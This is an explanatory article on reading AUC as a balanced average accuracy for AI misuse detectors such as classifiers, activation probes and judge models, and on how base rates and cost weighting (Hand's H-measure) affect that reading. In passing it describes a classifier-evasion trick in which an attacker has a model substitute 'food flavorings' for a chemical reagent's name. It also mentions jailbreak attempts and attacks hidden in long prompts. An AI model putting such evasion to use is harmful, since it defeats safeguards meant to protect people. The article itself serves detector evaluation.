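# AUC as balanced average accuracy: what it says about AI misuse detectors when base rates change

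## How a misuse detector is scored

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is a standard one-number summary of how well a test separates two groups. Doctors use it to grade diagnostic tests, and AI safety researchers use it, often under the name AUROC, to grade detectors that should pick out harmful uses of a language model from the far more common harmless ones. AUC runs from 0 to 1. A detector that scores cases at random gets about 0.5, and one that scores every harmful case above every harmless one gets 1.

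### Scores and thresholds

A detector is any system that scores an input, an output or a whole conversation for harm or misuse. Companies run detectors alongside their models because training a model to refuse harmful requests does not reliably stop a determined attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) gives this reason for the detectors built at Google DeepMind to identify requests for help with cyberattacks.

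An input classifier scores the user's prompt, and an output classifier scores the model's reply. Some harm is hard to see in either one alone. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* gives the example of an attacker who gets the model to write "food flavorings" in place of a chemical reagent's name. The reply looks harmless without the prompt that set up the code. Anthropic therefore moved to an "exchange" classifier, which scores the reply together with the prompt.

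A probe works on the inside of the model. At every token (a word or a piece of one) a language model computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and a probe is a small model that takes those numbers as input. The simplest kind, a linear probe, is ordinary logistic regression. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, use one to catch faulty tool calls, and Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, start from the same formula to catch harmful exchanges:

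score = σ(w · x + b)

Here x is the list of activations, w and b are learned from labelled examples, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The monitored model already computes the activations, so running a probe takes almost no extra compute.

A developer can also ask a second language model to judge whether a text is harmful. The judge tends to return a verdict without a score, which is a problem for computing an AUC. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful replies, leaves the WildGuard classifier out of its AUC comparison because WildGuard returns only a hard label. Researchers can often recover a score if they have access to the judge's token probabilities. *TWGuard* (2026) uses the probability of the guard model's first token, which is either "safe" or "unsafe". Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*,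 have a judge check each step an AI agent takes. They record the probability of "true" where the judge states its conclusion, and keep the highest value across all steps.

Keeping the highest value is a design choice that can greatly affect the results. Many detectors score every token and must then turn those scores into a single score or decision for the whole text. The detector in *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026), for example, flags a reply when one token scores very high or when two in a row score fairly high. Kramár and colleagues tested linear probes on attacks inside very long prompts full of code. A probe that averaged over all tokens missed 99% of the attacks. A probe that took the peak of a running average missed under 2%, but it also flagged 13.55% of the long harmless prompts, compared with 0.5% for the plain average.

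Someone then has to choose a threshold. The detector flags a case when the score reaches the threshold, and a flag may lead to a refusal, a second check that uses more compute, or a human review. *AERIC* (2026) describes a detector that scores a model's activations while the model writes its reply. At a threshold of 2.39, it flagged 4.8% of the safe replies in its calibration data and caught 76.6% of the harmful ones within their first 16 tokens. At 1.39, the two figures rose to 10% and 89.8%. These scores go above 1, so they aren't probabilities, but a threshold can still be set on them. The threshold in use and the rates it produces are together called the detector's operating point. Cunningham and colleagues, for instance, set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

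### Balanced test sets and rare harm

Researchers usually develop and test detectors on data with many harmful examples. Abbasi and colleagues reviewed eleven evaluations of detectors for hijacked agents. In the test sets that contained both classes, 16% to 86% of the examples were attacks or anomalies. Kramár and colleagues used a training set with 1,969 attacks among 3,175 examples, or 62%.

The messages a detector is meant to flag are much rarer in real traffic. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), Markov, Zhang and colleagues sampled user prompts to OpenAI's models and found that 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or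 mania.

The share depends on the setting and on what counts as harm. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) examines chats from a public arena, a site where people compare models, and at least one of its two detectors flagged 4.96% of user turns. Arena users often try jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards) and sexual roleplay, which raises the figure. These are also flags rather than confirmed cases, and the detectors often disagreed. A moderation system's harassment categories picked up only about one in ten of the turns that a word-list detector flagged.

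Test sets contain a larger share of harmful prompts than real traffic because random sampling finds too few. At a rate of 0.04%, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would hold about four cases of self-harm, too few to train on and barely enough to test with. Developers therefore search for harmful examples. Markov and colleagues sent human labellers the prompts that an earlier version of their detector had scored high or near 0.5, where it was least certain. This found up to 22 times as many examples of rare kinds of harm. Where they still had too few real cases, they had GPT-3, an early language model, write artificial ones. OpenAI likewise fills its pre-release tests with conversations it expects to go badly, and warns that the error rates from those tests do not represent average traffic.

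Training a detector doesn't require equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples. Tyagi (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on between one and ten harmful examples and found that adding many harmless ones worked better on average than matching the numbers. But the obvious way to get enough harmful examples is to collect them deliberately, and the share of harmful examples in the resulting dataset then reflects how it was collected.

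### Counting right and wrong decisions

Once a detector has a threshold, every case falls into one of four boxes. A truly harmful case is a positive and a truly harmless case is a negative. A positive that the detector flags is a true positive (TP), and a positive that it leaves alone is a false negative (FN). A negative that it flags is a false positive (FP), and a negative that it leaves alone is a true negative (TN). Suppose a test has 1,000 cases, 100 of them harmful, and comes out like this:

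| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 (TP) | 20 (FN) | 100 |
| Harmless | 90 (FP) | 810 (TN) | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The usual measures all come from these counts.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (true positive rate, recall) | share of positives that the detector flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80/100 = 0.80 |
| Specificity | share of negatives that it leaves unflagged | TN / (TN + FP) | 810/900 = 0.90 |
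| False positive rate | share of negatives that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 90/900 = 0.10 |
| Accuracy | share of all decisions that are right | (TP + TN) / all cases | 890/1,000 = 0.89 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and specificity | (sensitivity + specificity) / 2 | 0.85 |
| Precision | share of flagged cases that are truly positive | TP / (TP + FP) | 80/170 ≈ 0.47 |
| Base rate (prevalence) | share of all cases that are positive | (TP + FN) / all cases | 100/1,000 = 0.10 |

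Accuracy is the most natural of these measures but the least useful for rare harm. A detector that flags nothing would be right on the 900 harmless cases, giving it an accuracy of 0.90, higher than that of the detector in the table. Markov and colleagues met the same problem when they audited their human labellers. Harmful examples were so scarce that agreement between labeller and auditor could be arbitrarily high because both passed the same harmless text. They stopped using accuracy and audited a sample they had picked to contain likely harm.

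Balanced accuracy removes this loophole, since a detector that flags nothing has a sensitivity of 0 and a specificity of 1, and the mean is 0.5. The two kinds of accuracy are closely related. *Introducing DeepBalance* (2017) treats balanced accuracy as a weighted accuracy in which each class gets a weight of one half. Plain accuracy is the same sum with the classes weighted by how common they are:

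accuracy = base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × specificity

For the table, this gives 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.89, as it should. So balanced accuracy is the accuracy the detector would have if half of all cases were harmful and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same.

Sensitivity, specificity and the false positive rate each use a single row of the count table, so adding more harmless cases of the same kind does not change them. Precision uses both rows and falls sharply when harm is rare.

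### The ROC curve and its area

All of these figures are for a single threshold. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows sensitivity and the false positive rate at every threshold, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis.

For example, a detector might score two harmful cases at 0.9 and 0.6, and four harmless cases at 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The ROC curve starts with the threshold above 0.9, where the detector flags nothing. The threshold then drops one score at a time. Each harmful case it reaches moves the curve up by 1/2, because there are two of them, and each harmless case moves it right by 1/4, because there are four.

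| Threshold | Newly flagged case | Sensitivity | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | harmful | 1/2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | harmless | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| 0.6 | harmful | 1 | 1/4 |
| 0.3 | harmless | 1 | 1/2 |
| 0.2 | harmless | 1 | 3/4 |
| 0.1 | harmless | 1 | 1 |

The curve has height 1/2 over the first quarter of the horizontal axis and height 1 over the rest. The AUC is the area under the curve, which is 1/4 × 1/2 + 3/4 × 1 = 7/8.

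We can also get 7/8 without using thresholds. Pairing each harmful case with each harmless one gives 2 × 4 = 8 pairs. The harmful case that scored 0.9 outscores all four harmless cases. The one that scored 0.6 outscores three of them, but not the one that scored 0.7. So the harmful case scores higher in seven of the eight pairs.

To see why the two counts must agree, divide the square that holds the curve into a grid, with a column for each harmless case and a row for each harmful one. Each cell stands for one pair and has an area of 1/8, and it lies under the curve exactly when the harmful case of the pair has the higher score. Flach (2019), in *Performance Evaluation in Machine Learning*, draws this for five positives and five negatives. Five of the 25 cells lie above his curve, so the AUC is 20/25, or 0.8. If a harmful and a harmless case tie, the curve cuts diagonally through their cell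 and the pair counts half. In general, then, with S₊ the score of a random positive and S₋ the score of a random negative:

AUC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

This formula depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring all six scores in the example leaves the AUC at 7/8. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) relies on this to compare language models as judges. One judge may give consistently higher or lower scores than another, but their AUCs are the same if they produce the same ranking.

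The base rate doesn't enter either. Copy each harmless case a thousand times and there are 8,000 pairs, of which 7,000 are in the right order. Yeats and colleagues call AUC "invariant to class imbalance" and prefer it for that reason when they compare models that make errors at different rates. (The copies, of course, score exactly as the originals did.)

### Detector A

Six cases are too few to illustrate harm that occurs once in thousands of cases, so it helps to have an idealised detector as well, which we'll call detector A. Its scores for harmless cases follow a normal distribution with mean 0, and its scores for harmful cases follow one with mean 2. Both distributions have a standard deviation of 1.

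The pairwise formula gives the AUC as the chance that a random harmful score minus a random harmless one is above zero. This difference is normal, with mean 2 and variance 1 + 1 = 2, so the AUC is Φ(2/√2) ≈ 0.921, where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. *TRACE* reports similar AUCs for three real detection methods, from 0.851 to 0.980 on one of its test sets.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
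|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.739 |
| 1 | 0.841 | 0.159 | 0.841 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.739 |
| 3 | 0.159 | 0.001 | 0.579 |

Threshold 1 lies halfway between the two means and gives detector A its best balanced accuracy, about 0.841, so no threshold reaches 0.92. Plain accuracy can go well above 0.92 when harmful cases are rare, because it then depends mostly on the harmless cases. If one case in a thousand is harmful, detector A with a threshold of 3 classifies 99.8% of cases correctly but misses 84% of the harmful ones.

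Carrington, Manuel and colleagues (2021) found in *Deep ROC Analysis and AUC as Balanced Average Accuracy* that AUC equals a kind of balanced average accuracy. This gives some basis for reading "AUC 0.92" as "right 92% of the time, on average". Is detector A right that often, and is that still true when harmful cases fall from half of a test set to one in several thousand?

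## The view that AUC is a balanced average accuracy

Detector A is right 92% of the time on average, but only if we average in a particular way. Carrington and colleagues described this method of averaging in a March 2021 preprint, and *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* published the final version in 2022. Most of the group work in medicine or health research, and they wanted a better explanation of what an AUC of 0.8 means.

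### From pairs to single cases

According to Carrington and colleagues, people usually explain an AUC of 0.8 in one of two ways. The first is that 0.8 lies between 0.5, which is no better than chance, and 1, which is perfect. This is true, but it doesn't tell anyone how many errors to expect. The second is the pairwise reading, in which a random positive outscores a random negative 80% of the time. This is exact, but the group object that "ranking is not decision-making". A doctor has to decide whether to treat the one patient in the room. Likewise, a misuse detector gets one conversation and either flags it or doesn't.

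The pairwise reading of AUC made more sense in its original setting. Flores, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, list thirteen ways of reading AUC and trace this one to psychology experiments in which subjects were given one signal and one blank and had to pick the signal. A misuse detector does not receive conversations in pairs guaranteed to contain exactly one harmful conversation.

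Improvements in AUC are also hard to interpret in terms of pairs. If a new version of a detector raises AUC from 0.90 to 0.92, it puts two more pairs in every hundred in the right order. But if the order changes only among cases that score well below the threshold, the new version flags exactly the same cases as the old one.

Carrington and colleagues therefore wanted an interpretation of AUC that applied to single cases and treated the two classes equally at any base rate. Plain accuracy doesn't treat them equally, because it weights each class by how common it is. Sensitivity alone is also inadequate, because a test can raise it by flagging more cases, whether or not they are positive.

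### Deriving the identity

The average height of a curve is the area under it divided by its width. The horizontal axis of the ROC plot runs from 0 to 1, so the width is 1 and the area equals the average height. The height is sensitivity. Writing x for the false positive rate:

AUC = ∫₀¹ sensitivity(x) dx

So AUC is the average sensitivity, with every false positive rate from 0 to 1 counting equally.

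Averaging evenly over false positive rates is equivalent to drawing thresholds at random from the scores of harmless cases. A harmless case picked at random is equally likely to have any rank among the harmless cases, so when its score is used as the threshold, the false positive rate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

The second step measures the same area sideways. Cut it into thin horizontal strips instead of vertical ones. At height y, where the sensitivity is y, the strip runs from the curve to the right-hand edge of the plot. Its length is one minus the false positive rate, which is the specificity:

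AUC = ∫₀¹ specificity(y) dy

AUC is thus also the average specificity over all sensitivities, weighted equally. By the same argument as before, drawing thresholds at random from the scores of harmful cases gives the same average.

The third step is almost trivial. Both averages equal AUC, so their mean does too:

AUC = ½ × (average sensitivity over false positive rates) + ½ × (average specificity over sensitivities)

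Sensitivity is the detector's accuracy on positives, and specificity is its accuracy on negatives. The right-hand side averages the accuracy within each class and then gives the two classes equal weight, which is why Carrington and colleagues call it "balanced average accuracy". They acknowledge that textbooks already had the first two equations. They contributed the third and argued that it's the natural way to read an AUC.

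The toy set of two harmful and four harmless cases illustrates the identity. This table lists each score as a possible threshold, with the kind of case that received it.

| Threshold | Case with that score | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | harmful | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | harmless | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.625 |
| 0.6 | harmful | 1 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| 0.3 | harmless | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
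| 0.2 | harmless | 1 | 0.25 | 0.625 |
| 0.1 | harmless | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the average sensitivity, use the four harmless rows: (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.875. For the average specificity, use the two harmful rows: (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875. Both equal the AUC of 7/8. (The threshold of 0.6 happens to have a balanced accuracy of 0.875 as well, but that's a coincidence.)

### Tied scores

Carrington and colleagues derive the identity for continuous curves. They leave out the version for finite data, which they call "complex and meticulous", and point to results from their software instead. The pairwise count gives a short proof that also covers ties.

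If the threshold is set at each negative's score in turn, the detector flags every positive that reaches it. The average sensitivity is therefore the share of positive-negative pairs in which the positive scores at least as high as the negative, with ties counted in full. If the threshold is instead set at each positive's score in turn, the detector leaves unflagged only the negatives that score strictly lower. The average specificity is therefore the share of pairs in which the positive scores strictly higher, with ties excluded from that share. The mean of the two averages counts each tie as one half, as AUC does, so it equals AUC.

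For example, if the second harmful score in the toy set rises from 0.6 to 0.7, it ties with a harmless case and the AUC becomes 7.5/8, or 0.9375. The average sensitivity is now 1 and the average specificity is still 0.875. The AUC equals the mean of these two averages, but neither one alone. Flores and colleagues reach the same result in an appendix. Ties matter in practice because some detectors give only a few distinct scores, and for those detectors it isn't safe to report either average as the AUC.

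### Two sets of thresholds

The identity takes sensitivity from the harmless rows of the table above and specificity from the harmful rows, so it never uses both figures from the same row. A good detector gives harmless cases low scores, so thresholds at those scores are lenient and sensitivity is high. Thresholds at the scores of harmful cases are strict, which makes specificity high. The identity therefore uses each class's accuracy at thresholds that favor that class.

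For example, detector A's harmless scores centre on 0, and a threshold of 0 gives a sensitivity of 0.977 and a specificity of 0.5. Its harmful scores centre on 2, and a threshold of 2 gives a sensitivity of 0.5 and a specificity of 0.977. The average sensitivity of 0.921 is taken over thresholds scattered around 0, while the average specificity, also 0.921, is taken over thresholds scattered around 2. No single threshold achieves both averages, so detector A's balanced accuracy peaks at 0.84.

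In the abstract of the journal version, Carrington and colleagues call their reading "relevant to individuals instead of pairs". This seems only half right. The reading does describe single cases meeting a threshold, which is closer to how people use a detector. But the threshold is the score of a random case from the other class, so the reading still compares pairs. Asking whether a random harmful case reaches a threshold set by a random harmless case is the same as asking whether the first outscores the second.

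The complaint about small improvements also applies when AUC is read as balanced average accuracy. The two are the same number, so a two-point gain in one is a two-point gain in the other, and it can still come entirely from thresholds that don't affect any decision. Carrington and colleagues know this. They consider AUC over the whole curve too general and propose a version for parts of the curve. Their interpretation extends to this version more easily than the usual one does.

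### Average balanced accuracy is a different number

"Balanced average accuracy" is easy to confuse with "average balanced accuracy", and Carrington and colleagues warn against this in a section headed "AUC is not average balanced accuracy". To get average balanced accuracy, we compute balanced accuracy at each threshold, using the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, and average the results.

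It has a simple formula. Draw the thresholds from the scores of harmless cases. The average sensitivity is then AUC, as before. The false positive rate is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so it averages ½, and so does the specificity. That gives:

average balanced accuracy = ½ × (AUC + ½) = AUC/2 + ¼

If the thresholds come from the harmful cases instead, the average specificity is AUC and the average sensitivity is ½, so the average balanced accuracy is still AUC/2 + ¼. Any mixture of thresholds from the two classes therefore gives the same result.

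We can check this on the toy set. The six balanced accuracies in the table above add up to 4.125, and dividing by six gives 0.6875, which is 0.875/2 + 0.25. (Using only one class's rows takes more care in so small a set, because the case that sets the threshold is a large share of its class. If it counts as half flagged, each class separately gives 0.6875 too.)

| Detector | AUC | Average balanced accuracy |
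|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Toy set | 0.875 | 0.6875 |
| Detector A | 0.921 | 0.71 |
| Perfect detector | 1 | 0.75 |

The perfect detector in the last row scores below 1 because the average includes thresholds that make mistakes. A perfect detector gives every harmful case a higher score than every harmless one, so a threshold in the gap between the two groups makes no mistakes. But almost every threshold drawn from the scores lies inside one of the groups. A threshold at a typical harmless score catches all the harmful cases but also flags about half of the harmless ones, while one at a typical harmful score flags no harmless cases but misses about half of the harmful ones. Either way, the detector misclassifies half of one class on average, so its balanced accuracy averages (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75.

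Balanced average accuracy avoids this penalty by leaving out the class that supplies the thresholds. When it uses harmless scores as thresholds, it counts errors only on harmful cases, and vice versa, so a perfect detector scores 1.

Carrington and colleagues came close to the formula. They average balanced accuracy along the ROC curve, measuring each small step by how far it goes across plus how far it goes up, |dx| + |dy|. The whole curve then has a length of 2. They end up with four integrals and stop there, remarking that the result is more complex than AUC. Their working has a sign error: they replace |dx| + |dy| with dy − dx, although x and y rise together along the curve, so the step should be dy + dx. (As printed, the four terms cancel and give zero for every detector when taken over the whole curve.) With the sign corrected, the terms simplify:

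average balanced accuracy = ¼ × (∫ sensitivity dy + ∫ sensitivity dx + ∫ specificity dy + ∫ specificity dx)

= ¼ × (½ + AUC + AUC + ½) = AUC/2 + ¼

The first integral is ½ because sensitivity is y, and the last is ½ because specificity is 1 − x. The middle two are the two expressions for AUC derived earlier.

AUC/2 + ¼ goes up whenever AUC does, so both measures rank detectors in the same order. The difference between them matters when someone reads the number as a rate of correct decisions. For detector A, 92% and 71% are both averages over its thresholds, but 71% is closer to what most people would take "average accuracy" to mean. Even the 71% isn't a forecast of anyone's results, because a developer who can choose the threshold would not choose it at random. With a threshold of 1, detector A gets 84%.

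### Detectors with only one threshold

There is one case in which AUC does equal the balanced accuracy at a threshold. Some detectors return only "yes" or "no". Their ROC curve has a single point between the corners, at a false positive rate f and a sensitivity s, with straight lines joining it to (0, 0) and (1, 1). The area under the first line is a triangle, fs/2. The area under the second is a trapezium, (1 − f)(s + 1)/2. Adding them gives:

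AUC = (1 + s − f)/2 = (sensitivity + specificity)/2

Carrington and colleagues mention this result as already known and distinguish it from their own. It applies, for instance, to a decision rule that sorts cases into two groups without scoring them.

The result is an extreme case of tied scores, because every flagged case ties with every other flagged case. The detector from the count table in the first section has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Thresholds drawn from the harmless cases give an average sensitivity of 0.98, because nine out of ten of them are at "no", where the detector flags everything. Thresholds drawn from the harmful cases give an average specificity of 0.72. The mean of the two averages is 0.85, which is the detector's balanced accuracy.

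Computing an AUC from flags instead of scores can change the result, and standard software accepts either without a warning. Detector A's scores give an AUC of 0.921. If a researcher first turns those scores into flags, the AUC is 0.841 with a threshold of 1 and 0.579 with a threshold of 3. For the same reason, it would be unfair to compare an AUC computed from WildGuard's hard labels with the AUCs of detectors that return scores.

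Some published work also gives the formula for one threshold as the definition of AUC. In *A Review of Machine Learning Techniques in Imbalanced Data and Future Trends*, Jafarigol, Trafalis and Mohammadi (2023) cover 258 papers on learning from data in which one class is rare. They define the area under the ROC curve as (sensitivity + specificity)/2 and, in the same paragraph, describe AUC as threshold-invariant. Both can be true only if the detector has a single threshold, because the formula's value otherwise depends on the threshold. For detector A, the formula gives values from 0.5 to 0.841, all below the detector's AUC of 0.921.

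An older paper on the same subject, *Immune Centroids Oversampling Method for Binary Classification* (2015), has the same problem. It correctly describes AUC as the probability of telling signal from noise when given one of each. Two sentences later, it computes AUC as (1 + true positive rate − false positive rate)/2 without mentioning that this formula holds only for a single threshold. Both papers are about rare classes, where readers are especially likely to rely on AUC.

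Even Carrington and colleagues, in a case study of patients with sepsis, several times call AUC "average balanced accuracy", a name they reject four sections later. The mistake doesn't affect their figures, but it suggests that the word order does little to help readers tell the two quantities apart. Readers can tell which one a paper means by checking whether its sensitivity and specificity come from the same threshold.

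### Why the base rate drops out

The strongest argument for this reading is that it explains why AUC does not depend on the base rate. Sensitivity and specificity, as the count table showed, each depend on only one class. The thresholds come from the scores within one class at a time, so the size of the other class doesn't affect them. Each class gets a weight of one half, however many cases it has. If harmful cases fall from half of all traffic to one in ten thousand, and the distribution of scores within each class stays the same, no part of the formula changes.

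The same is true of average balanced accuracy, even when thresholds are drawn from all traffic. The average is AUC/2 + ¼ whether the thresholds come from harmful or harmless cases, so the mix of the two doesn't affect it. Nearly all the thresholds come from harmless cases when harm is rare, and about half do when the classes are equal, but the average is the same.

Average sensitivity and average specificity both equal AUC when no scores tie, so any weighted average of the two also equals AUC. Carrington and colleagues point this out, but they keep the weights at one half because only the simple average carries over to their version of AUC for part of a curve.

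This means we could weight the two averages by a realistic base rate, say 0.001 for harmful cases and 0.999 for harmless ones, and still get 0.921 for detector A. Because the base rate doesn't change the result, we have good reason to be suspicious of reading it as a success rate. The sensitivity and specificity in the sum come from different thresholds, so 0.921 doesn't mean that detector A is 92% accurate, on average, on traffic where one case in a thousand is harmful. If detector A has to use one threshold for everything, its accuracy on such traffic is about 50% at a threshold of 0 and 99.8% at a threshold of 3.

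Ignoring the base rate is useful for comparing detectors, though. Yeats and colleagues chose AUROC for this reason when they compared probes across 18 language models. The positives in their comparison are faulty tool calls, so the base rate is each model's own error rate. Under plain accuracy, a probe that flags nothing would score higher on a model that makes fewer mistakes.

The results from Yeats and colleagues give a little evidence that this worked. Among nine models with around 8 billion parameters, a model's accuracy at calling tools explained almost none of the variation in its probe's AUROC (R² = 0.005). Two larger models, CoALM-70B and phi-4, were right on only about 85% of their calls, yet their probes' AUROCs were about 0.08 higher. So AUROC doesn't seem to have simply reflected the error rate, though with only nine models, the low R² could also be luck. Yeats and colleagues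 also had a narrower use in mind than someone about to deploy a misuse detector. They needed a measure stable enough to compare probes, but it didn't need to predict how many calls a probe would get right.

Medical researchers choose AUC for similar reasons. *Do nutritional variables improve cardiovascular disease prediction?*, a comparison of machine learning models, uses AUC as its main measure partly because it is "less sensitive to class imbalance than raw accuracy". It also gives as reasons that AUC doesn't depend on a threshold and that doctors often care about ranking patients by risk. For ranking patients, the pairwise interpretation that Carrington and colleagues wanted to replace is arguably more direct.

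### What AUC implies about a single threshold

Anyone who deploys a detector has to use a particular threshold, and balanced average accuracy doesn't guarantee how well the detector performs at that threshold. Flores and colleagues make a related complaint about averaging sensitivity over false positive rates. In classical hypothesis testing, where sensitivity is called power, the tester is supposed to choose one false positive rate and then find the power at that rate, which an average over all rates doesn't give.

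AUC sets a lower bound on the balanced accuracy at a detector's best threshold. Suppose that no threshold has a balanced accuracy above b. Then sensitivity never exceeds the false positive rate by more than 2b − 1, and the largest possible area under the curve is 1 − 2(1 − b)². With b = 0.8, this area is 0.92, so every detector with an AUC of 0.92 has some threshold with a balanced accuracy of at least 0.8. This guarantee is much weaker than "right 92% of the time", and it doesn't identify the threshold or establish that its false positive rate is acceptable.

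Two more imaginary detectors show how much detectors with the same AUC can differ. Detector B scores 60% of harmful cases above every harmless case, and the other 40% are mixed evenly among the top-scoring 40% of harmless cases. Detector C scores 8% of harmless cases, perhaps fiction about crime, above every harmful case, and the rest below every harmful case. Both have an AUC of 0.92. The last column of the table uses a false positive rate of 0.1%, similar to the refusal rate that Cunningham and colleagues chose for their exchange classifier.

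| Detector | AUC | Best balanced accuracy at any threshold | Sensitivity at a false positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.84 | 14% |
| B | 0.92 | 0.80 | 60% |
| C | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0% |

All three detectors have the same balanced average accuracy, which does not change with the base rate. When each uses the threshold that maximizes its balanced accuracy, Detector B scores lowest and Detector C highest. But Detector B catches by far the most harm at the strict threshold, while Detector C catches none until it flags 8% of harmless cases.

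## The view that AUC averages over the wrong conditions

Detectors A, B and C all have an AUC of 0.92, but which one a developer should choose depends on how bad a missed harmful case is compared with a false alarm. Nobody has to specify this to compute AUC. However, the statistician David Hand argued in *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) that using AUC to measure how well a detector makes decisions involves an implicit assumption about how bad the two errors are, and that this assumption differs for each detector.

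### Choosing thresholds by cost

Hand's argument starts with two kinds of error, misses and false alarms, each with its own cost. Correct decisions cost nothing. Only the ratio of the two costs affects the choice of threshold, so we can scale them to add up to 1 and write c for the false alarm's share. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, c is 0.1. (Hand's 2009 paper uses the miss's share instead, which changes nothing of substance.) With a base rate of p, the expected loss per case is:

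loss = c × (1 − p) × false positive rate + (1 − c) × p × (1 − sensitivity)

If a share q of the cases with a given score is harmful, flagging one of them has an expected loss of c(1 − q), and leaving it alone has an expected loss of (1 − c)q. Flagging has the lower expected loss when q is above c. If c is 0.1, the best threshold is the score at which one case in ten is harmful.

Each value of c therefore has its own best threshold. A developer who doesn't yet know the costs may still have some idea of which values are likely. They can give each value of c a weight, find the lowest loss the detector can achieve at that value, and take the weighted average of these losses. Hand doesn't object to this procedure, but he asks which weights turn the average into AUC.

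The answer is the set of weights that makes the thresholds follow the scores of all cases, harmful and harmless together. Write f₊ and f₋ for the score densities of the two classes, so that the density of all scores is g = p f₊ + (1 − p) f₋. At the best threshold c equals q, which is p f₊ / g. It follows that c × g = p f₊ and (1 − c) × g = (1 − p) f₋. Putting these into the loss and averaging over thresholds gives:

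average loss = p(1 − p) × ∫ [false positive rate × f₊ + (1 − sensitivity) × f₋] dt

The first term in the integral comes to the chance that a random harmless case outscores a random harmful one, which is 1 − AUC. The second term comes to the same thing from the other side. So:

average loss = 2p(1 − p)(1 − AUC)

A higher AUC always means a lower average loss, but the weights in that average depend on the detector. The thresholds follow the detector's scores, and c equals q at each threshold, so the weights on c are the distribution of the detector's calibrated scores. (A calibrated score equals the actual frequency of harmful cases among those that receive it.) This distribution reflects how well the detector can tell cases apart and carries no information about how bad it is to miss a harmful one.

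### A different standard for each detector

Detectors A and B both have an AUC of 0.92 on the same problem, but the two AUCs average over different beliefs about how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. Suppose that half of all cases are harmful. Detector B then identifies 30% of cases as certainly harmful and 30% as certainly harmless. The remaining 40% are equally likely to be harmful or harmless. Detector B's AUC therefore puts 40% of the weight on the belief that the two errors are equally bad, and 60% on the belief that one of them doesn't matter. Detector A's AUC puts no weight on exact equality, and about 27% on the range in which neither error is more than three times as bad as the other.

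Hand gives a similar pair of ROC curves, each with an AUC of 0.75. For one, AUC implies a probability of about 0.7 that the two errors are equally serious, and for the other it implies a probability of 0. He calls this absurd, because the seriousness of an error doesn't depend on which detector made it. He compares it to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then declaring the one with the larger number taller.

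Hand also shows on real data that the choice of measure can change which model ranks higher. He fitted two logistic models to data on a small set of bank customers. The second had the higher AUC, 0.591 against 0.567, but the first did slightly better on his proposed fixed-cost measure, 0.038 against 0.035. Both models are barely better than chance and he gives no margins of error, so the example proves only that a reversal can happen.

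### The H-measure

Hand's replacement, the H-measure, follows the same procedure but uses the same weights for every classifier. Ideally, the researcher would choose these weights from knowledge of the problem. As a default, Hand proposed the Beta(2,2) distribution, whose density is 6c(1 − c). It peaks where the two errors are equally bad and falls to zero where either one is harmless. He rejected a flat distribution because it would treat extreme differences in severity as just as likely as moderate ones.

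The measure then compares the detector's average loss with that of a detector whose scores carry no information, which can do no better than flag everything or flag nothing, whichever is cheaper:

H = 1 − (average loss) / (average loss without information)

H is 0 for a useless detector and 1 for a perfect one. Unlike AUC, it depends on the base rate. Hand considers this unavoidable because the loss depends on how many cases of each kind there are.

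Researchers who tried the measure on rare classes soon ran into a problem with the default. One of them had a base rate of 0.00032. If the two errors are about equally bad and harm is that rare, flagging nothing is nearly always the best policy, and the measure has little left to reward. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, therefore moved the peak of the distribution to c = p. At a base rate of one in 1,000, the most likely belief is then that a miss is 999 times as bad as a false alarm. Their new default is Beta(1 + p, 2 − p). (They say that it reduces to Beta(2,2) when the classes are equal, but it gives Beta(1.5,1.5).)

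The new distribution peaks in a sensible place but is very wide. At a base rate of one in 10,000, it is almost a straight line sloping down from c = 0 to c = 1. Half of its weight falls on values of c above 0.29, where a miss counts as less than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm. Few people who look for bomb-making requests would give those values so much weight.

The next table gives H for the three detectors, with Beta(2,2) for the equal classes and the newer default for the rare one.

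| Detector | AUC | H, half of cases harmful | H, one case in 10,000 harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.58 | below 0.01 |
| B | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.92 | 0.87 | below 0.01 |

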